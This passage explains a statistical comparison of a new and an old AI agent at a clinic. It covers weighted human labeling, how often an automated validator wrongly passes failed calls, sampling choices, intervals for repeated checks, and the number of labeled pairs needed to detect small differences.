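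The new agent is an estimated 4 points worse, with a 95% interval of about −10 to +2. Without the weights, the estimate would have been −6. The clinic can't yet conclude that the new agent is worse, but the 8-point improvement is well outside the interval.

The same weights give completion rates of 69% for the new agent and 73% for the old one. They also show that the validator passed about 66% of the new agent's failed calls but only 46% of the old agent's, which explains its mistake. If the clinic had labeled only the old agent's calls and applied those error rates to the new agent, it would have estimated the new agent's completion rate at 91%.

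Choosing the extra 100 scenarios at random would have narrowed the interval slightly, from ±6.1 points to about ±5.7. The clinic gives up that precision to read more of the failures that its validator missed. The 240 scenarios in the first group contain 96 such failures, compared with about 56 if it had stopped at the random sample. Concentrating on scenarios where validators disagree is a less promising way to save labels. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) found that this did markedly worse than uniform sampling, while its own adaptive method saved 10.4% of the labels.

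The clinic should decide the number of labels in advance or use an interval designed for repeated checks. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, an ordinary 95% interval recalculated after every run contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of cases. An interval designed for repeated checks did so in 99.5% of cases but was wider.

Detecting a small difference reliably takes many labels. Li estimates that if two versions get different results on 25% of tasks, it takes about 780 labeled pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference on future tasks, or 610 with a fairly informative validator. With 300 pairs, the clinic has enough evidence to delay the release but not to rank the two agents. The 36 scenarios in the first group that only the old agent completed are a good place to start looking for what the new version does wrong.
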